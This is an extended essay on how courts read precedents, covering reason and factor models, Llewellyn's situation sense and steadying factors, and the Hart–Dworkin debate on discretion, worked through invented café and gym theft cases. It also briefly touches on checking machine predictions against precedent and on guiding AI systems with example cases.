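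Lamond (2005), in *Do precedents create rules?*, denies that precedents lay down rules, mainly because courts routinely distinguish them, which is hard to reconcile with the usual point of having rules. He thinks an earlier decision provides a special kind of reason for deciding the same way. The earlier court weighed everything in the case before it, and later courts must treat its assessment as correct, so they cannot distinguish the case by pointing to a fact that was already present in it. A second café owner cannot escape liability by arguing that he too charges nothing for his hooks, because that would imply that Marsh should have lost. This explains why judges describe the facts at length when only a few appear in the holding, since the full description records what the winning side's reasons had to outweigh.

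A judge who thinks Marsh should have lost must therefore set that opinion aside and ask whether the broken lock is a better argument than the café owner had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that this works only if people can make such comparisons, and that Alexander doubts they generally can. McBride's *No Reasons* (2018) adds that Lamond misdescribes Joseph Raz's rule account in important ways, so a defender of rules might have a better version than the one Lamond rejects.

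Horty's reason model grew out of Lamond's proposal, but it requires less of the judge. She only has to check whether her decision would reverse a ranking that an earlier court made, which she can do by comparing lists of factors. She does not have to estimate how strong the café owner's argument was.

Horty also replies to the complaint that judges who may rewrite a rule are not bound by it. He traces the usual limits on distinguishing, that a judge may only narrow the old rule and must preserve the earlier result, to Raz and the English legal scholar A. W. B. Simpson. Horty proves that a judge who keeps within these limits, precisely stated, can reach the same decisions as one who respects the ranking. In his version, she narrows the old rule by adding an exception for the reason behind her own decision. She may say that a business must take care of belongings it invites customers to leave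 "unless the thief had to break a lock", because Marsh still wins under that rule, but not "unless the business charged nothing", because Marsh would then lose. On Horty's account, the purpose of the limits is to keep the courts' ranking of reasons consistent. Without that purpose they look rather arbitrary, since a judge who can improve a rule might as well be free to improve it in any way she likes.

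This refutes the claim that only rules bind. Suppose a judge sincerely believes that nobody should have to pay for a service that was given away free. If she accepts that the reason in Marsh's case was the invitation, she must still rule for the plaintiff in {*p1*, *d1*}, against her own opinion. No exceptionless rule forces her to, because a single new factor for the defendant could change the answer. What remains of Alexander's objection is that if a judge can nearly always find a new factor, the ranking will rarely stop her from doing what she wants.

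### Who decides which factors a case contains?

The counts above assume that everybody agrees on the factors, but in a real dispute lawyers argue about those too. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) sets out standard forms of legal argument and the questions an opponent can ask about each. One form relies on a "knockout" factor, which by its nature outweighs anything on the other side. The opponent can cite a precedent in which that factor was present and the side it favoured lost, or can deny that the factor is present in the new case. If neither a precedent nor a knockout factor resolves the issue, the judges have to state their own preference, based on the values that a ruling for each side would promote.

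A fact can also be too weak to favor either side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* gives an example from trade secrets law, where taking security measures helps a company's case and taking none hurts it. If a company did just enough to avoid blame but too little to help its case, its security is neutral.

Suppose a gym member leaves her phone in an unlocked locker opposite the reception desk. The receptionist can see the locker doors but not inside them. There is no broken lock, so the case contains *p1* and *d1*. The only question is how to classify the receptionist's partial view.

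| How the court classifies the view | Strict reading of Marsh's case | Loose reading of Marsh's case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff could see the place (*p2*, for the member) | Member wins | Member wins |
| Neutral | Open | Member wins |
| Staff could not watch the phone (a new factor for the gym) | Open | Open |

On the reason model, a judge can therefore rule for the gym even if she accepts the loosest reading of the precedent. She only has to treat the poor view as a point in the gym's favour. Lawyers routinely distinguish cases by pointing either to a missing factor that helped the earlier winner or to a new factor that helps the other side. If the judges in Marsh's case treated the invitation as sufficient, a later court following the reason model cannot distinguish the case merely because a good view is missing. But the court can often describe that absence as a new factor.

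The problem of generality also arises here, because someone has to decide how broadly to define a factor before a model can use it. If *p1* means that a *café* invited its customers to leave things, it is absent from every dispute about a gym. Cardozo and Bartlett's disagreement in *MacPherson* about which kind of danger mattered can also be described as a disagreement about how broadly to define a factor. They could have reached opposite results even if they had agreed entirely on how to rank reasons.

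Several people share the task of identifying factors. The trial court decides what the receptionist could see. Lawyers and judges decide whether that matters in law, though earlier opinions may have settled the question. When scholars test a computer model, they or their assistants read the cases and enter the factors by hand. None of them is completely free, since Llewellyn counted misclassifying the facts in the record among the illegitimate techniques. A court could not honestly find that the receptionist had a clear view of the phone, but it could honestly find her view of the doors either adequate or inadequate. Horty has extended his model to cover features that vary in degree, which required him to refine the ranking of reasons. The extension can represent how well the receptionist could see, but someone must still specify which side that helps and by how much.

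### Checking a machine's answer against precedent

Much of the recent work on these models concerns computer programs that predict court decisions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* examines how to tell whether such a prediction is consistent with precedent. Its examples are trade secret disputes. The plaintiff's case is stronger if the plaintiff took security measures or the defendant obtained the secret by deception, and weaker if people could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart.

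Real courts do not always respect earlier rankings, and the paper includes two conflicting decisions. The plaintiff won the first case, but the defendant won the second, even though he had fewer factors on his side and the plaintiff had more. A third dispute falls under both precedents, so the *a fortiori* test requires a ruling for the plaintiff under one and for the defendant under the other. To deal with such conflicts, the model also records each case's date and court, since a court's rank and the date of its decision affect which precedent it must follow.

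A check of this kind would be useful for catching predictions that a precedent rules out. In the nine-case example, it would reject a ruling for a café whose staff could see the coat. But it would accept either answer in the gym dispute, and it would depend on someone entering the right factors. It could also wrongly reject an acceptable prediction if the person who entered Marsh's case recorded the reason as *p1* alone, when a respectable lawyer would have read the case more narrowly.

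*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers a more ambitious use of precedents, in which developers guide an AI system with examples. One kind of system relies on the general grasp of words such as "just" and "fair" that it picked up from its training data. Another is given cases that illustrate just and fair decisions, looks for a pattern in them and applies it to new problems. The paper suggests that examples should make the results more predictable, because they give the values specific content and because the developers understand that content better, having chosen how the system extrapolates from it.

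That last condition matters a great deal, because Marsh's case settles one, two, three or six of the nine combinations, depending on which model of precedent a court uses and how it reads the opinion. Developers who supplied only the facts and the result would have told the system that a café must pay for a coat on a hook its staff can see, but not what to do about the phone.

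## What decides between several correct readings?

If the precedents and accepted method leave a court with several correct readings, something else must explain its choice. Llewellyn wrote in 1950 that the choice is often almost automatic, because a distinction that is always technically possible may be "psychologically or sociologically unavailable". No rule prevents the judges in the gym dispute from confining Marsh's case to coats on open hooks, but that reading may never occur to them if they think a gym obviously ought to look after its lockers.

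### Tradition, temper and sense

Llewellyn thought a court's tradition, temper and sense of the situation were the most frequent influences on its choice between correct readings, and usually the strongest.

By tradition Llewellyn meant the way judges work in a given period. From about 1820 to 1850, American courts worked in what he called the Grand Style. Judges welcomed precedents but tested them before relying on them. As Covell explains, they considered the reputation of the judge who had written the earlier opinion, whether the rule fitted a broader principle that made sense, and what would happen if they applied it. From about 1880 to 1910 the Formal Style prevailed. Judges held that rules decide cases and that only legislatures should make policy. They wrote opinions as deductions with one inevitable conclusion, and used principles to reject decisions that did not fit.

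A Grand Style judge in the gym dispute would ask why the café court had protected customers and whether that reason applied to lockers. A Formal Style judge would ask whether a gym was a "business" that "invites customers to leave belongings", and would write as if the answer followed from those words. Llewellyn objected that she would still be making a choice. Becht reports Llewellyn's view that the Formal Style hid judges' creative work and so forced them to do it haphazardly. Llewellyn thought courts had been returning to the Grand Style since about 1920, although many opinions kept the language of the Formal Style.

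Some readers doubted that anyone could classify a whole period under one style, since judges decide cases and write opinions so differently. Patrick Rohan, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, notes this doubt in a detailed 1963 critique, which shares its main title, *The Common Law Tradition*, with Llewellyn's book.

Temper is the tradition as the court's current members modify it. Llewellyn described two extreme types of judge. One likes to create, accepts risk and treats law as a tool for justice and the general welfare. The other likes order, has seen too many foolish innovations and thinks the legislature should make major changes. Most judges fall between them, and the mixture on a court affects how boldly it reads its precedents.

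Llewellyn thought the sense of the situation (the court's grasp of what rule would work well for that type of dispute) mattered at least as much as tradition and temper. His evidence was that judges depart from their usual style when they feel strongly enough. At the height of the Formal Style, they greatly expanded precedents to issue labour injunctions against strikes and picketing, and did the same with the Constitution's due process clause to strike down business regulations. Even the most creative court will readily apply an old formula to the letter if it gives a sensible result.

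As part of this argument, Llewellyn estimated that the authorities line up almost automatically behind the sensible result in "some six appealed cases out of ten." In these cases, judges reading an inconvenient precedent quickly notice a way to distinguish it, and a sentence in a helpful one seems to state the true rule. In the other four, the authorities are hard to square with the sensible result, or the judges cannot tell what that result is. Llewellyn gave no count or source for the figure, so it is best treated as an experienced reader's guess.

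Rohan compares Llewellyn's views with Cardozo's remark that nine-tenths of appeals are predetermined, and thinks Llewellyn would have put the share slightly lower. Such an estimate is also a guess about how clear a case seems to its judges, who might all find it clear but for different reasons, or even favor opposite sides. If most appeals are easy, situation sense matters mainly in the few hard ones, where Rohan thinks it helps judges least.

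### The type of situation and the people in it

Suppose the gym member is a student whose stolen phone held the only recordings of her late father's voice, and the gym belongs to a rich chain. Llewellyn called such facts "fireside" equities. They make a judge want to help one side, but they have little to do with what the rule about lockers should be.

Llewellyn wanted judges to look at the type of situation rather than the particular parties. People who exercise have to put their phones somewhere. The gym chooses the locks and hears about every theft, while each member knows only about her own. Those facts would be much the same if the member were rich and the gym were struggling, and they give the judge some reason to require gyms to take care. Other typical facts favor the gym, since members know what their phones are worth and can insure them or leave them at home.

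Llewellyn thought it dangerous for judges to respond mainly to the particular controversy, because it may be unusual and because they find it hard to separate their general sense of fairness from their feelings about the people involved. A judge who wants to rescue one litigant tends to invent an exception for that case alone. Lawyers then cite the exception in disputes where it makes no sense, and the law becomes more complicated. He understood the proverb "hard cases make bad law" in this way.

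He did not want judges to suppress their sympathy completely. It could prompt them to look for a wider problem, and if they found one, the sad facts could help them make a better rule for everyone. But they might also find that the student deserved no special protection, or that the court could not protect her without causing worse trouble elsewhere.

Rohan uses *MacPherson* to show why this distinction is harder to apply than it sounds. Llewellyn treated the wheel supplier's clean record as a fireside equity in Buick's favour. Rohan accepted that a judge should ignore that a plaintiff is a widow and a defendant is a railway, but he thought a manufacturer's safety record was at least relevant to how much care it should have taken. He seems right, because a long record without defects is a typical fact about mass production as well as a reason to feel sorry for Buick.

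A judge also has to decide how widely to define the type. The gym dispute could be about lockers in gyms, free storage in any business, or theft by strangers generally. Llewellyn admitted that a court could not make this choice by rule. He advised judges to go only as far as they were sure they understood the whole situation in practice, and to prefer the narrower version when in doubt. The advice is sensible, but a confident judge may be wrong about how much she understands. She also still faces much the same problem as a lawyer deciding how broadly to describe the facts of a precedent.

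Llewellyn thought even great judges could have this problem. His book includes one example of Cardozo at his best and two in which, Llewellyn thought, Cardozo did badly because he had not grasped the type of situation.

### Correct only for the right reason

Llewellyn held that a technique is correct only when a court uses it to further what it sees as the sense of the situation. This condition about motive also applies to literal readings. By 1950, he thought, a court acted incorrectly if it applied even a well-established rule where the rule made no sense, unless it honestly felt that the duties of its office forced it to.

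He also wrote that judges have more leeway when the need is greater, so they may strain an authority further in an extreme case than in an ordinary one. He thought good judges feel this "in their bones" and disagree only about what makes sense and how great the need is.

Both limits depend on the court's own view. A judge who sincerely believes that businesses should never pay for thefts by strangers satisfies the first limit, and the stronger her belief, the more freely she may reshape Marsh's case.

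The judges who issued the labour injunctions apparently felt a desperate need, so by Llewellyn's test they may have used their leeway correctly. Yet in 1932 Congress sharply restricted the federal courts' power to issue such orders. Llewellyn could say that the judges misjudged the situation. But his condition requires only that a court further what it *sees* as sense, so it allows sincere error, though it rules out corruption and indifference.

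### The fourteen steadying factors

A judge is restrained by more than her conscience. In his 1960 book, Llewellyn listed fourteen features of American appellate courts that make their decisions more regular. The explanations below follow Covell's account.

| Steadying factor | How it makes decisions more regular |
|---|---|
| 1. Law-conditioned officials | Judges are trained American lawyers and see disputes as lawyers do. |
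| 2. Legal doctrine | Rules and principles control clear cases and guide doubtful ones. |
| 3. Known doctrinal techniques | Judges handle authorities in ways the profession recognizes. |
| 4. Responsibility for justice | Judges feel a duty to reach a just result. |
| 5. One single right answer | Judges work on the premise that each case has one. |
| 6. An opinion of the court | Judges publish their reasons, which indicate how they will decide similar cases. |
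| 7. A frozen record from below | The facts come from the trial court, and nobody may add new ones. |
| 8. Issues limited, sharpened and phrased in advance | Lawyers have already reduced the dispute to definite questions. |
| 9. Adversary argument by counsel | Each side finds authorities and points out the consequences of a ruling. |
| 10. Group decision | Several judges together tend to be less extreme than one alone. |
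| 11. Judicial security and honesty | Judges have protection from people who object to their decisions. |
| 12. A known bench | Lawyers can study how the sitting judges think and work. |
| 13. The general period-style and its promise | Judges of the same period share a way of working. |
| 14. Professional judicial office | The office presses its holder to be impartial. |

Llewellyn had reservations about almost every factor. Doctrine often supports either side, and the known techniques leave judges wide discretion. The duty to do justice can conflict with the duty to follow doctrine. Judges sometimes react to facts that the frozen record leaves out, and a court's habits can change quickly. He considered judicial office the most important factor, but stressed that judges' personalities differ greatly.

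Adversary argument is only as good as the lawyers' work. In *Comment*, a 1962 response to the book, Missouri chief justice Hyde repeats Llewellyn's report that several judges found most of the written arguments they received barely passable or worse. Hyde adds that lawyers would be surprised at how much research judges have to do themselves in almost every case.

The fifth factor is odd, because Llewellyn had argued for decades that disputed appeals have more than one correct answer. But a false belief in a single right answer can still steady a judge, because she will probably keep looking for it after she has noticed which side she likes.

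Several factors would make a bad court as predictable as a good one. If three of five judges always favour businesses, a lawyer who knows the bench can confidently predict that the gym will win, even though the law has little to do with the result. Llewellyn saw this problem and wrote that an adequate court needs upright judges with reasonable judgment, and that its results must be somewhat predictable regardless of who the judges are. Shared training, published reasons and the duties of office might provide that kind of predictability, whereas knowledge of individual judges only helps a lawyer forecast what those judges will do.

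Most of Llewellyn's fourteen steadying factors are also features of courts, not of the precedents, so another reader of the same cases, such as an AI agent, would not automatically have them.

### Reckonability and the fifteen states

Llewellyn used "reckonability" for how far a skilled lawyer can predict a court's decision. He meant "reasonable regularity of decision", not certainty, which he thought impossible and undesirable. He believed an average lawyer could improve her predictions within hours by reading a series of recent opinions for what had troubled the court and what had helped it, instead of only for what it had held.

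When the rule fits the situation, she can predict the result fairly confidently and can also see how the law is likely to develop. When it doesn't, some judges will follow the rule and others will find a way around it, so the outcome depends on other things, including how well earlier judges drafted the rule. Llewellyn thought the best rules state both their reason and their scope. The café court might have written that a business must take care of belongings it invites customers to leave *because customers cannot watch them while using its services*. A later judge could apply that to a gym fairly easily. Llewellyn conceded that such rules are rare.

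This is why Llewellyn thought the Grand Style was more predictable than the Formal Style, although formal opinions look more certain. Grand Style judges try to remove conflicts between rules and good sense. They also keep improving the rules, so that even mediocre judges can apply them and get the same results.

Rohan doubted that lawyers would benefit. He suspected that they were unhappy because courts sometimes went against the precedents to reach an unexpectedly fair result. He thought that a lawyer who could have either precedent or situation sense on her side in her next appeal would probably choose precedent. Llewellyn would reply that a bad precedent is risky to rely on, since a capable opponent may persuade the court to abandon it. That is true of a court that works in the Grand Style, but the lawyer first has to know whether hers does.

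Llewellyn sampled fifteen states, three from each of five regions, to find out how common the style was. According to Becht, he took a current series of cases from each state and read until he had found four that openly used situation sense to test or shape a rule. The number of cases he had to read indicated how typical this was. If he found four before he had seen a fair selection of the court's judges, he read more.

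He called eleven of the fifteen samples "striking and conclusive". Washington's court used situation sense unusually often. The samples from Indiana, Missouri and Kansas were consistent with his thesis but not very persuasive, and he described Missouri's as close to neutral. Only the Alabama sample contradicted it, because he found little or no open use of situation sense there.

Alabama's result shows that a court could fail the test. But someone who reads until he finds four examples will succeed with any court that ever produced four, so the strength of the evidence depends on how long the search took. Llewellyn alone decided what counted as an example, as he did with the sixty-four techniques. Because he looked for open uses of situation sense, the samples are good evidence that judges in many states thought it proper to discuss whether a rule made sense. They are much weaker evidence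 that situation sense decided the cases, and they do not directly test whether lawyers could have predicted the results.

Hyde, whose own court had produced one of the weaker samples, still found the general picture accurate. He wrote that most judges undoubtedly seek results that are both good law and good sense. His remark is useful evidence of what judges try to do, but a judge looking for good sense may mistake her own opinion for it.

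### Whose sense of the situation?

Llewellyn sometimes wrote as if the right answer could be found in the facts. He quoted Levin Goldschmidt, a German legal historian and commercial lawyer, who held that every common pattern of facts contains its own natural rules. Goldschmidt thought lawmakers should uncover this "immanent law", which varies with time and place.

Charles Clark, a federal appeals judge, and David Trubek thought this was misleading. In *The Creative Role of the Judge* (1961), they argued that significant cases require judges to choose between values, and that no one should deny it. Rohan quotes their conclusion: "There are no immanent laws, easily grasped; no precise rules." As Rohan understands the argument, a judge who believes she has found the answer in the situation may feel less responsible for having chosen it. Another judge, Charles Desmond, warned that "common sense"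 and "justice" could disguise subjectivism unless judges had permanent norms to guide them.

Llewellyn denied that situation sense was a hunch, and wrote that a judge with only a "gut-reaction" had to keep searching. Becht, who also defends the idea, agrees that Goldschmidt's theory is controversial but thinks Llewellyn can do without it. In Becht's view, a judge can separate typical facts from personal ones whatever she believes about the source of values, provided she thinks people can know something about right and wrong.

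This defence justifies the method, but not the idea that the situation supplies the answer. Having to write a rule for all gyms and all members does restrain a judge, because she cannot simply reward the student she pities. But she still has to decide whether it matters more that gyms can prevent thefts or that members can insure their phones, and the facts alone do not settle that. Clark and Trubek are right that she chooses between values, though Rohan considered their criticism overstated and thought the judges who reviewed the book had not been misled.

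Disagreement between competent judges is a more serious difficulty. Rohan quotes Judge Henry Friendly's observation that "what one judge regards as sense, another often considers nonsense". Rohan thought few judges would say that situation sense would noticeably reduce the number of four-to-three decisions. He suggested that Llewellyn's theory might be a "second cousin" of the illusion that every case has one right answer.

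Rohan also found that situation sense meant different things in different cases. In *Legniti v Mechanics & Metals National Bank* (1921), New York's highest court enforced a spoken agreement to transfer twenty thousand pounds sterling by cable, despite strong objections based on a statute requiring certain contracts to be in writing. Llewellyn approved because traders customarily made such agreements orally. Two years later, in *Whiting v Hudson Trust Co*, a trustee had taken money from one estate to pay another. The court refused to hold the bank liable because the trustee had labelled the account "special" and not "trustee". Llewellyn, who described himself as a banking lawyer, knew that this rule saved banks trouble but thought it was wrong, partly because banks are well placed to watch such accounts. Rohan found no formula that explained when Llewellyn would side with commercial practice,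 as he did in *Legniti* but not in *Whiting*.

Julius Cohen's 1962 review, *Llewellyn's Lea-Ways*, constructs the best reply on Llewellyn's behalf. It argues that nobody needs to prove which values are ultimately right. On this view, judges share a culture and a craft, within which a solution can feel right to people who know the work. They can check that feeling by comparing reports, much as doctors use patients' reports to locate pain. The more that qualified observers agree, the more reliable the feeling is.

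This reply works where observers agree, but in the divided cases that worried Rohan and Friendly, it implies that situation sense is not reliable enough to settle the matter. If agreement is the only evidence of sensitivity, a defender cannot dismiss the dissenting judges as lacking it without making the test worthless. Llewellyn came close to dismissing them this way when he wrote that a man either has some sensitivity to the world and to legal doctrine or has none. Cohen also cited research that cast some doubt on whether judges can reliably sense the wider community's values.

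Llewellyn conceded much of this himself. He told lawyers that when good sense points in more than one direction, they must work out how the particular court will see it, and that even then a hard choice remains "a chancy one". This is adequate advice for a lawyer predicting a decision, but a judge can't use it, because she needs to know what makes sense rather than predict her own view.

Lawyers can also mislead judges about the situation. Rohan pointed out that the same book tells judges to look for the sensible answer and teaches advocates to make their client's answer look like it. As a safeguard, Llewellyn suggested that judges picture how the business works from day to day, because those details are hard to fake. For example, the gym's lawyer may call the lockers a mere courtesy, but that is hard to believe if the gym forbids bags on the exercise floor. Hyde's remark about independent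 research is also somewhat reassuring. Neither helps much if both sides describe the lockers accurately but disagree about who should bear the loss.

Rohan's complaint about precedent is harder to answer. He found little indication in Llewellyn of when, if ever, a court should follow a precedent that conflicts with its sense of the situation. Llewellyn said that judges may feel their office forces them to apply a senseless rule, and that major departures should be rare, but he left each judge to decide when her office forces her.

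Cohen's main objection was to the evidence. Llewellyn presented decisions that he thought made sense, often without explaining which values had conflicted or why one should prevail. He also judged them after he knew the result, when almost any outcome can look sensible. Cohen asked how many lawyers could have predicted *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad*, a famous 1928 New York case, or would have seen its good sense before the court announced it. He proposed giving lawyers the problem in advance and comparing their answers with the eventual decision. Researchers could ask each lawyer both which side would win and which side ought to. That would separate two claims that Llewellyn tended to treat as one, because lawyers might predict the winner very well while disagreeing completely about who should win.

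## Is the choice made by law or by the judge?

If two honest judges can use accepted techniques properly and still read the same precedents differently, it is hard to say whether the law or the judge decides the case. The best-known answers come from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and his American critic Ronald Dworkin.

We can compare them using an invented appeal in which the gym member's case reaches the state's highest court. The trial judge found that the gym had known for months that thieves could easily force its lockers, so the gym must pay if it owed her any care at all. Besides Marsh's case, the judges have three decisions by lower appellate courts. In the first, a customer won after a theft from an umbrella stand beside a theatre's ticket desk. In the second, a customer won after a theft from an open shoe rack beside a bowling alley's counter. In the third, the court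 held that a commercial swimming pool owed nothing to a swimmer whose watch disappeared from a closed cupboard.

Competent lawyers would accept either a broad or a narrow reading of Marsh's case. On the broad reading, a business must take reasonable care of whatever it invites customers to leave, so the member wins. On the narrow reading, it owes care only for things its staff can see, so the gym wins.

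### Hart's core and edge

Hart (1961) begins *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, by comparing precedents, which guide people by example, with statutes, which guide them by words. A father can teach his son how to behave in church by telling him that men and boys must take off their hats, or by taking off his own and telling the boy to watch. A boy who has only the example must guess which parts of it matter, including whether he must use the same hand as his father.

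Words seem more certain, but Hart argued that they also leave some cases undecided. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether the rule covers roller skates or a toy electric car. Hart called this "open texture". A rule has a core of plain cases, on which people generally agree, and borderline cases, where there are reasons both for and against applying it.

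Hart traced the uncertain edges of rules to two human limitations. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they missed. People who ban cars from a park have chosen quiet over driving, but they may never have asked whether quiet matters more than a child's fun with a toy car, so someone has to decide that later. Hart did not think lawmakers should try to prevent this with very detailed rules, because they would be settling questions before they understood them.

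In the gym case, Hart's judge would ask whether a locker is enough like an open hook in the legally relevant respects. She can give reasons for her answer, but Hart thought such a conclusion "is in effect a choice". Her choice also makes law for the next dispute.

This case is open because a later court may narrow the earlier rule, not only because language is vague. The judges in Marsh's case wrote about businesses and belongings, and a gym is plainly a business and a phone plainly a belonging. Hart allowed for narrowing separately from vagueness. He wrote that a court bound by a precedent may still add an exception to its rule or drop a restriction from it, and that nobody can list all the differences that might justify an exception. According to *Legal Realism and ‘Working’ Rules*, Brian Leiter suggests that the realists also thought the uncertainty comes from how lawyers decide which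 rule a case or statute contains, not from the rule itself. More careful drafting by the café court would therefore have removed only some of the leeway.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller attacked the core as well. He imagined people setting up a fully working military truck in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but that Fuller denied anyone could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for. His example shows that a rule's purpose can make an apparently plain case doubtful. It casts little doubt on a case about a second coat on a second café's hook, where the café rule's wording and purpose agree.

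### Mistaking the edge for the whole

Hart's main opponents were sceptics who concluded from borderline cases that rules do not bind judges at all. Some pointed out that rules have exceptions nobody can list in advance. Hart replied that "a rule that ends with the word ‘unless …’ is still a rule." In his example, a person may break a promise to visit a friend in order to look after someone who is dangerously ill, but still has a duty to keep promises.

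Other sceptics pointed out that judges often decide by intuition. Hart compared such judges to experienced chess players, who move a bishop correctly without thinking about the rule. The players are still following the rule if they would cite it when challenged and criticize others for breaking it. He accepted that judges sometimes only pretend to follow rules, but he thought most did not.

Sceptics also argued that the law is whatever the highest court says it is, because nobody can reverse that court. Hart answered by comparing the court to a game's official scorer. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, his decision is final but still mistaken, because his job is to apply the game's scoring rule. If he always ignored the rule and everybody accepted this, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

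Hart illustrates the sceptical view with Llewellyn's early remark about rules as "pretty playthings", which Llewellyn had largely taken back before Hart's book came out. *The Way The Law Is* (1995) says it is a caricature to describe the realists as radical rule-sceptics, since some of them helped write statutes. Llewellyn himself spent years on the Uniform Commercial Code, which suggests he thought rules had some effect.

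Hart's replies also do not refute the thesis that several answers can be correct. He wrote that no single method determines what rule a precedent stands for and that no wording of the rule is uniquely correct. He even wrote that the most basic rules of a constitution may raise a question "to which there is no answer—only answers". He differed from Llewellyn mainly in emphasis, adding that there is very little doubt about the rule in the vast majority of decided cases.

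Hart also noticed that courts can enlarge their own leeway. Before *Rex v Taylor*, it was unclear whether England's Court of Criminal Appeal could depart from its own precedents in matters of personal liberty. The court ruled that it could, and later judges accepted the ruling. Hart thought the court had claimed a power and succeeded in gaining it. Some of Llewellyn's accepted techniques may have become acceptable in the same way, so judges have partly made their own limits.

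### Three kinds of discretion

Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, objected that "discretion" can mean three things. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in the sense that he must use judgment, because experience is hard to compare. An umpire has it in the sense that no other official can reverse his decision. A sergeant ordered to take any five men has it in the sense that his superior has set no standard for the choice.

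The judges in the gym case need judgment and their decision is final, but neither fact frees them from legal standards. A sergeant who was told to take his most experienced men but took five recruits has disobeyed, even if nobody ever corrects him. Hart had made much the same point about finality with his example of a scorer, so he and Dworkin disagree only about whether judges are free of legal standards in borderline cases. Roger Shiner, a legal philosopher, thinks nobody can establish that Hart's judges are free in this way, but that Hart's metaphors invite the accusation.

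Dworkin argued that judges are still bound when no rule settles a case or the rules lead to an unacceptable result, because law contains principles as well as rules. His best-known example is *Riggs v Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. Read literally, the statutes on wills gave him the property. The court refused to let him have it, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought a valid rule settles any case it covers, while a principle can be outweighed by another and still be law.

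In the gym case, one principle might be that a business should be responsible for the trust it invites, and another that people should look after their own property. If both are part of the state's law, the judge may not ignore either, but she still has to decide which matters more here. Dworkin has shown that she is not free to decide as she likes just because no rule settles the case, but he has not yet explained how she should weigh the principles.

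### Fit and justification

Dworkin's later work tries to explain it. Scott Shapiro warns in a guide to the debate that Dworkin's 1967 critique of Hart's kind of theory differs dramatically from his 1986 critique. The later approach goes back to a 1975 article, *Hard Cases*. According to Legal Theory Lexicon's *Fit and Justification* (2004), it holds that a judge in a hard case should choose the interpretation that best fits and justifies the existing law.

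*Natural Law Revisited* (Dworkin, 1982) illustrates this with a novel that several authors write in turn, a chapter each. Suppose one of them receives the opening chapters of *A Christmas Carol* and must decide whether Scrooge was born wicked or became wicked in a greedy society. If the chapters rule out one interpretation, she must use the other. If both fit equally well, she should choose the one that makes the better novel. If the one she prefers fits slightly worse, she must weigh its advantages against the passages she would have to treat as mistakes. A judge does the same with past decisions, but looks for the interpretation that makes them most just.

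The gym case resembles the last of these situations. The narrow reading fits all four decisions, while the broad reading fits three and requires treating the swimming pool case as a mistake. Dworkin suggested that a judge might set a rough threshold of fit and then choose the most just reading that passes it. Judges can then disagree about where to set the threshold as well as about which reading is most just.

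| | Believes businesses should pay for thefts they could have prevented | Believes customers should look after their own things |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a reading that fits three of the four decisions | Broad reading, member wins | Narrow reading, gym wins |
| Accepts only a reading that fits all four | Narrow reading, gym wins | Narrow reading, gym wins |

In the bottom left cell, past decisions make a judge rule against her own view of what is fair. Dworkin described this kind of constraint when he wrote that a judge who believes in consumers' rights cannot find them in a long, unbroken series of decisions for manufacturers. New York's decisions before *MacPherson* were mixed, which gave Cardozo more leeway. Dworkin praised him for finding, in a variety of cases, the principle on which modern negligence law rests.

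The threshold is less firm than it looks in the table, because Dworkin thought a reading that was much more just could pass with a worse fit. A judge who feels strongly about the gym member might therefore move from the bottom row to the top. But Dworkin insisted that calling earlier decisions mistakes counts against a reading. In the gym case, the court would be saying that the judges in the swimming pool case acted without a good principle, and treating the gym worse than those judges treated the pool.

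Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) doubts that fit with past decisions rules out much. When the actor Patrick Duffy left the TV series *Dallas*, the writers killed off his character. When he returned a season later, they explained that the character's wife had dreamed his death. The new episodes were consistent with the old ones, so coherence alone permits drastic changes. Dworkin could answer that this was hardly the best continuation, since it made a whole season pointless. But that answer relies more on the quality of the story than on fit, and the corresponding question in law is about justice, where judges disagree most.

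### Can both judges be right?

Suppose the two judges in the top row of the table vote differently. Both have read every decision accurately, applied the same threshold and followed their sincere views about justice. A critic of Dworkin can say that neither has made an error, so the law did not determine the choice between the readings.

Dworkin accepted that judges with different political morals will disagree, and that neither side can prove the other wrong. He denied that this makes both answers equally good. A critic who disagrees seems to assume that a claim can be true only if someone could demonstrate it to every rational person, and nobody can demonstrate that assumption either. Dworkin also accepted that two interpretations might occasionally tie. For example, he thought *Hamlet* was equally valuable whether or not Hamlet and Ophelia had been lovers, so that question has no right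 answer. But he thought ties were very unlikely, and that a judge needs an argument to show that a legal question has no right answer.

This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from disagreement that no answer is better, but it does not show that either judge failed to do her job. "Error" can mean reaching the wrong answer or breaching a duty, and a judge who reasons carefully from a mistaken view of fairness may do the first without the second. The critic is therefore right that both judges may have acted properly, but she has not shown that both are right about the law.

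If the gym lost, Hart would say that the court created the duty after the theft and applied it retrospectively, while Dworkin would say that the gym had the duty all along. *Dworkin on Hart*, a set of Pomona College course notes, points out that people trying to obey the law may be equally unsure what it requires on either account, though Dworkin's sounds fairer. A good lawyer consulted before the theft would have told the gym owner that such a case could go either way.

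The theories also differ on what a judge should look for. Suppose a cheap new insurance policy would cover members' phones if gyms were never liable. A judge who is openly making a rule for the future can give that fact full weight. Dworkin's judge can use it only if it helps show the earlier decisions in a better light, which is doubtful because the policy did not exist when the courts made them.

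### Why appeals look so open

Llewellyn and Hart give such different impressions of how much doubt there is in the law partly because they looked at different disputes. Llewellyn studied appeals, and, as Schauer pointed out, disputes with a clear answer are rarely appealed.

This selection can have a large effect. Suppose 10,000 people a year lose belongings at businesses in Marsh's state, and the law is plain in 9,900 of those cases and doubtful in 100. If the losing parties appeal in ten of the plain cases and forty of the doubtful ones, 80 per cent of appeals will be doubtful, compared with one per cent of all the disputes. A scholar who concluded from these appeals that the law seldom settles anything would be wrong, even after reading every one accurately.

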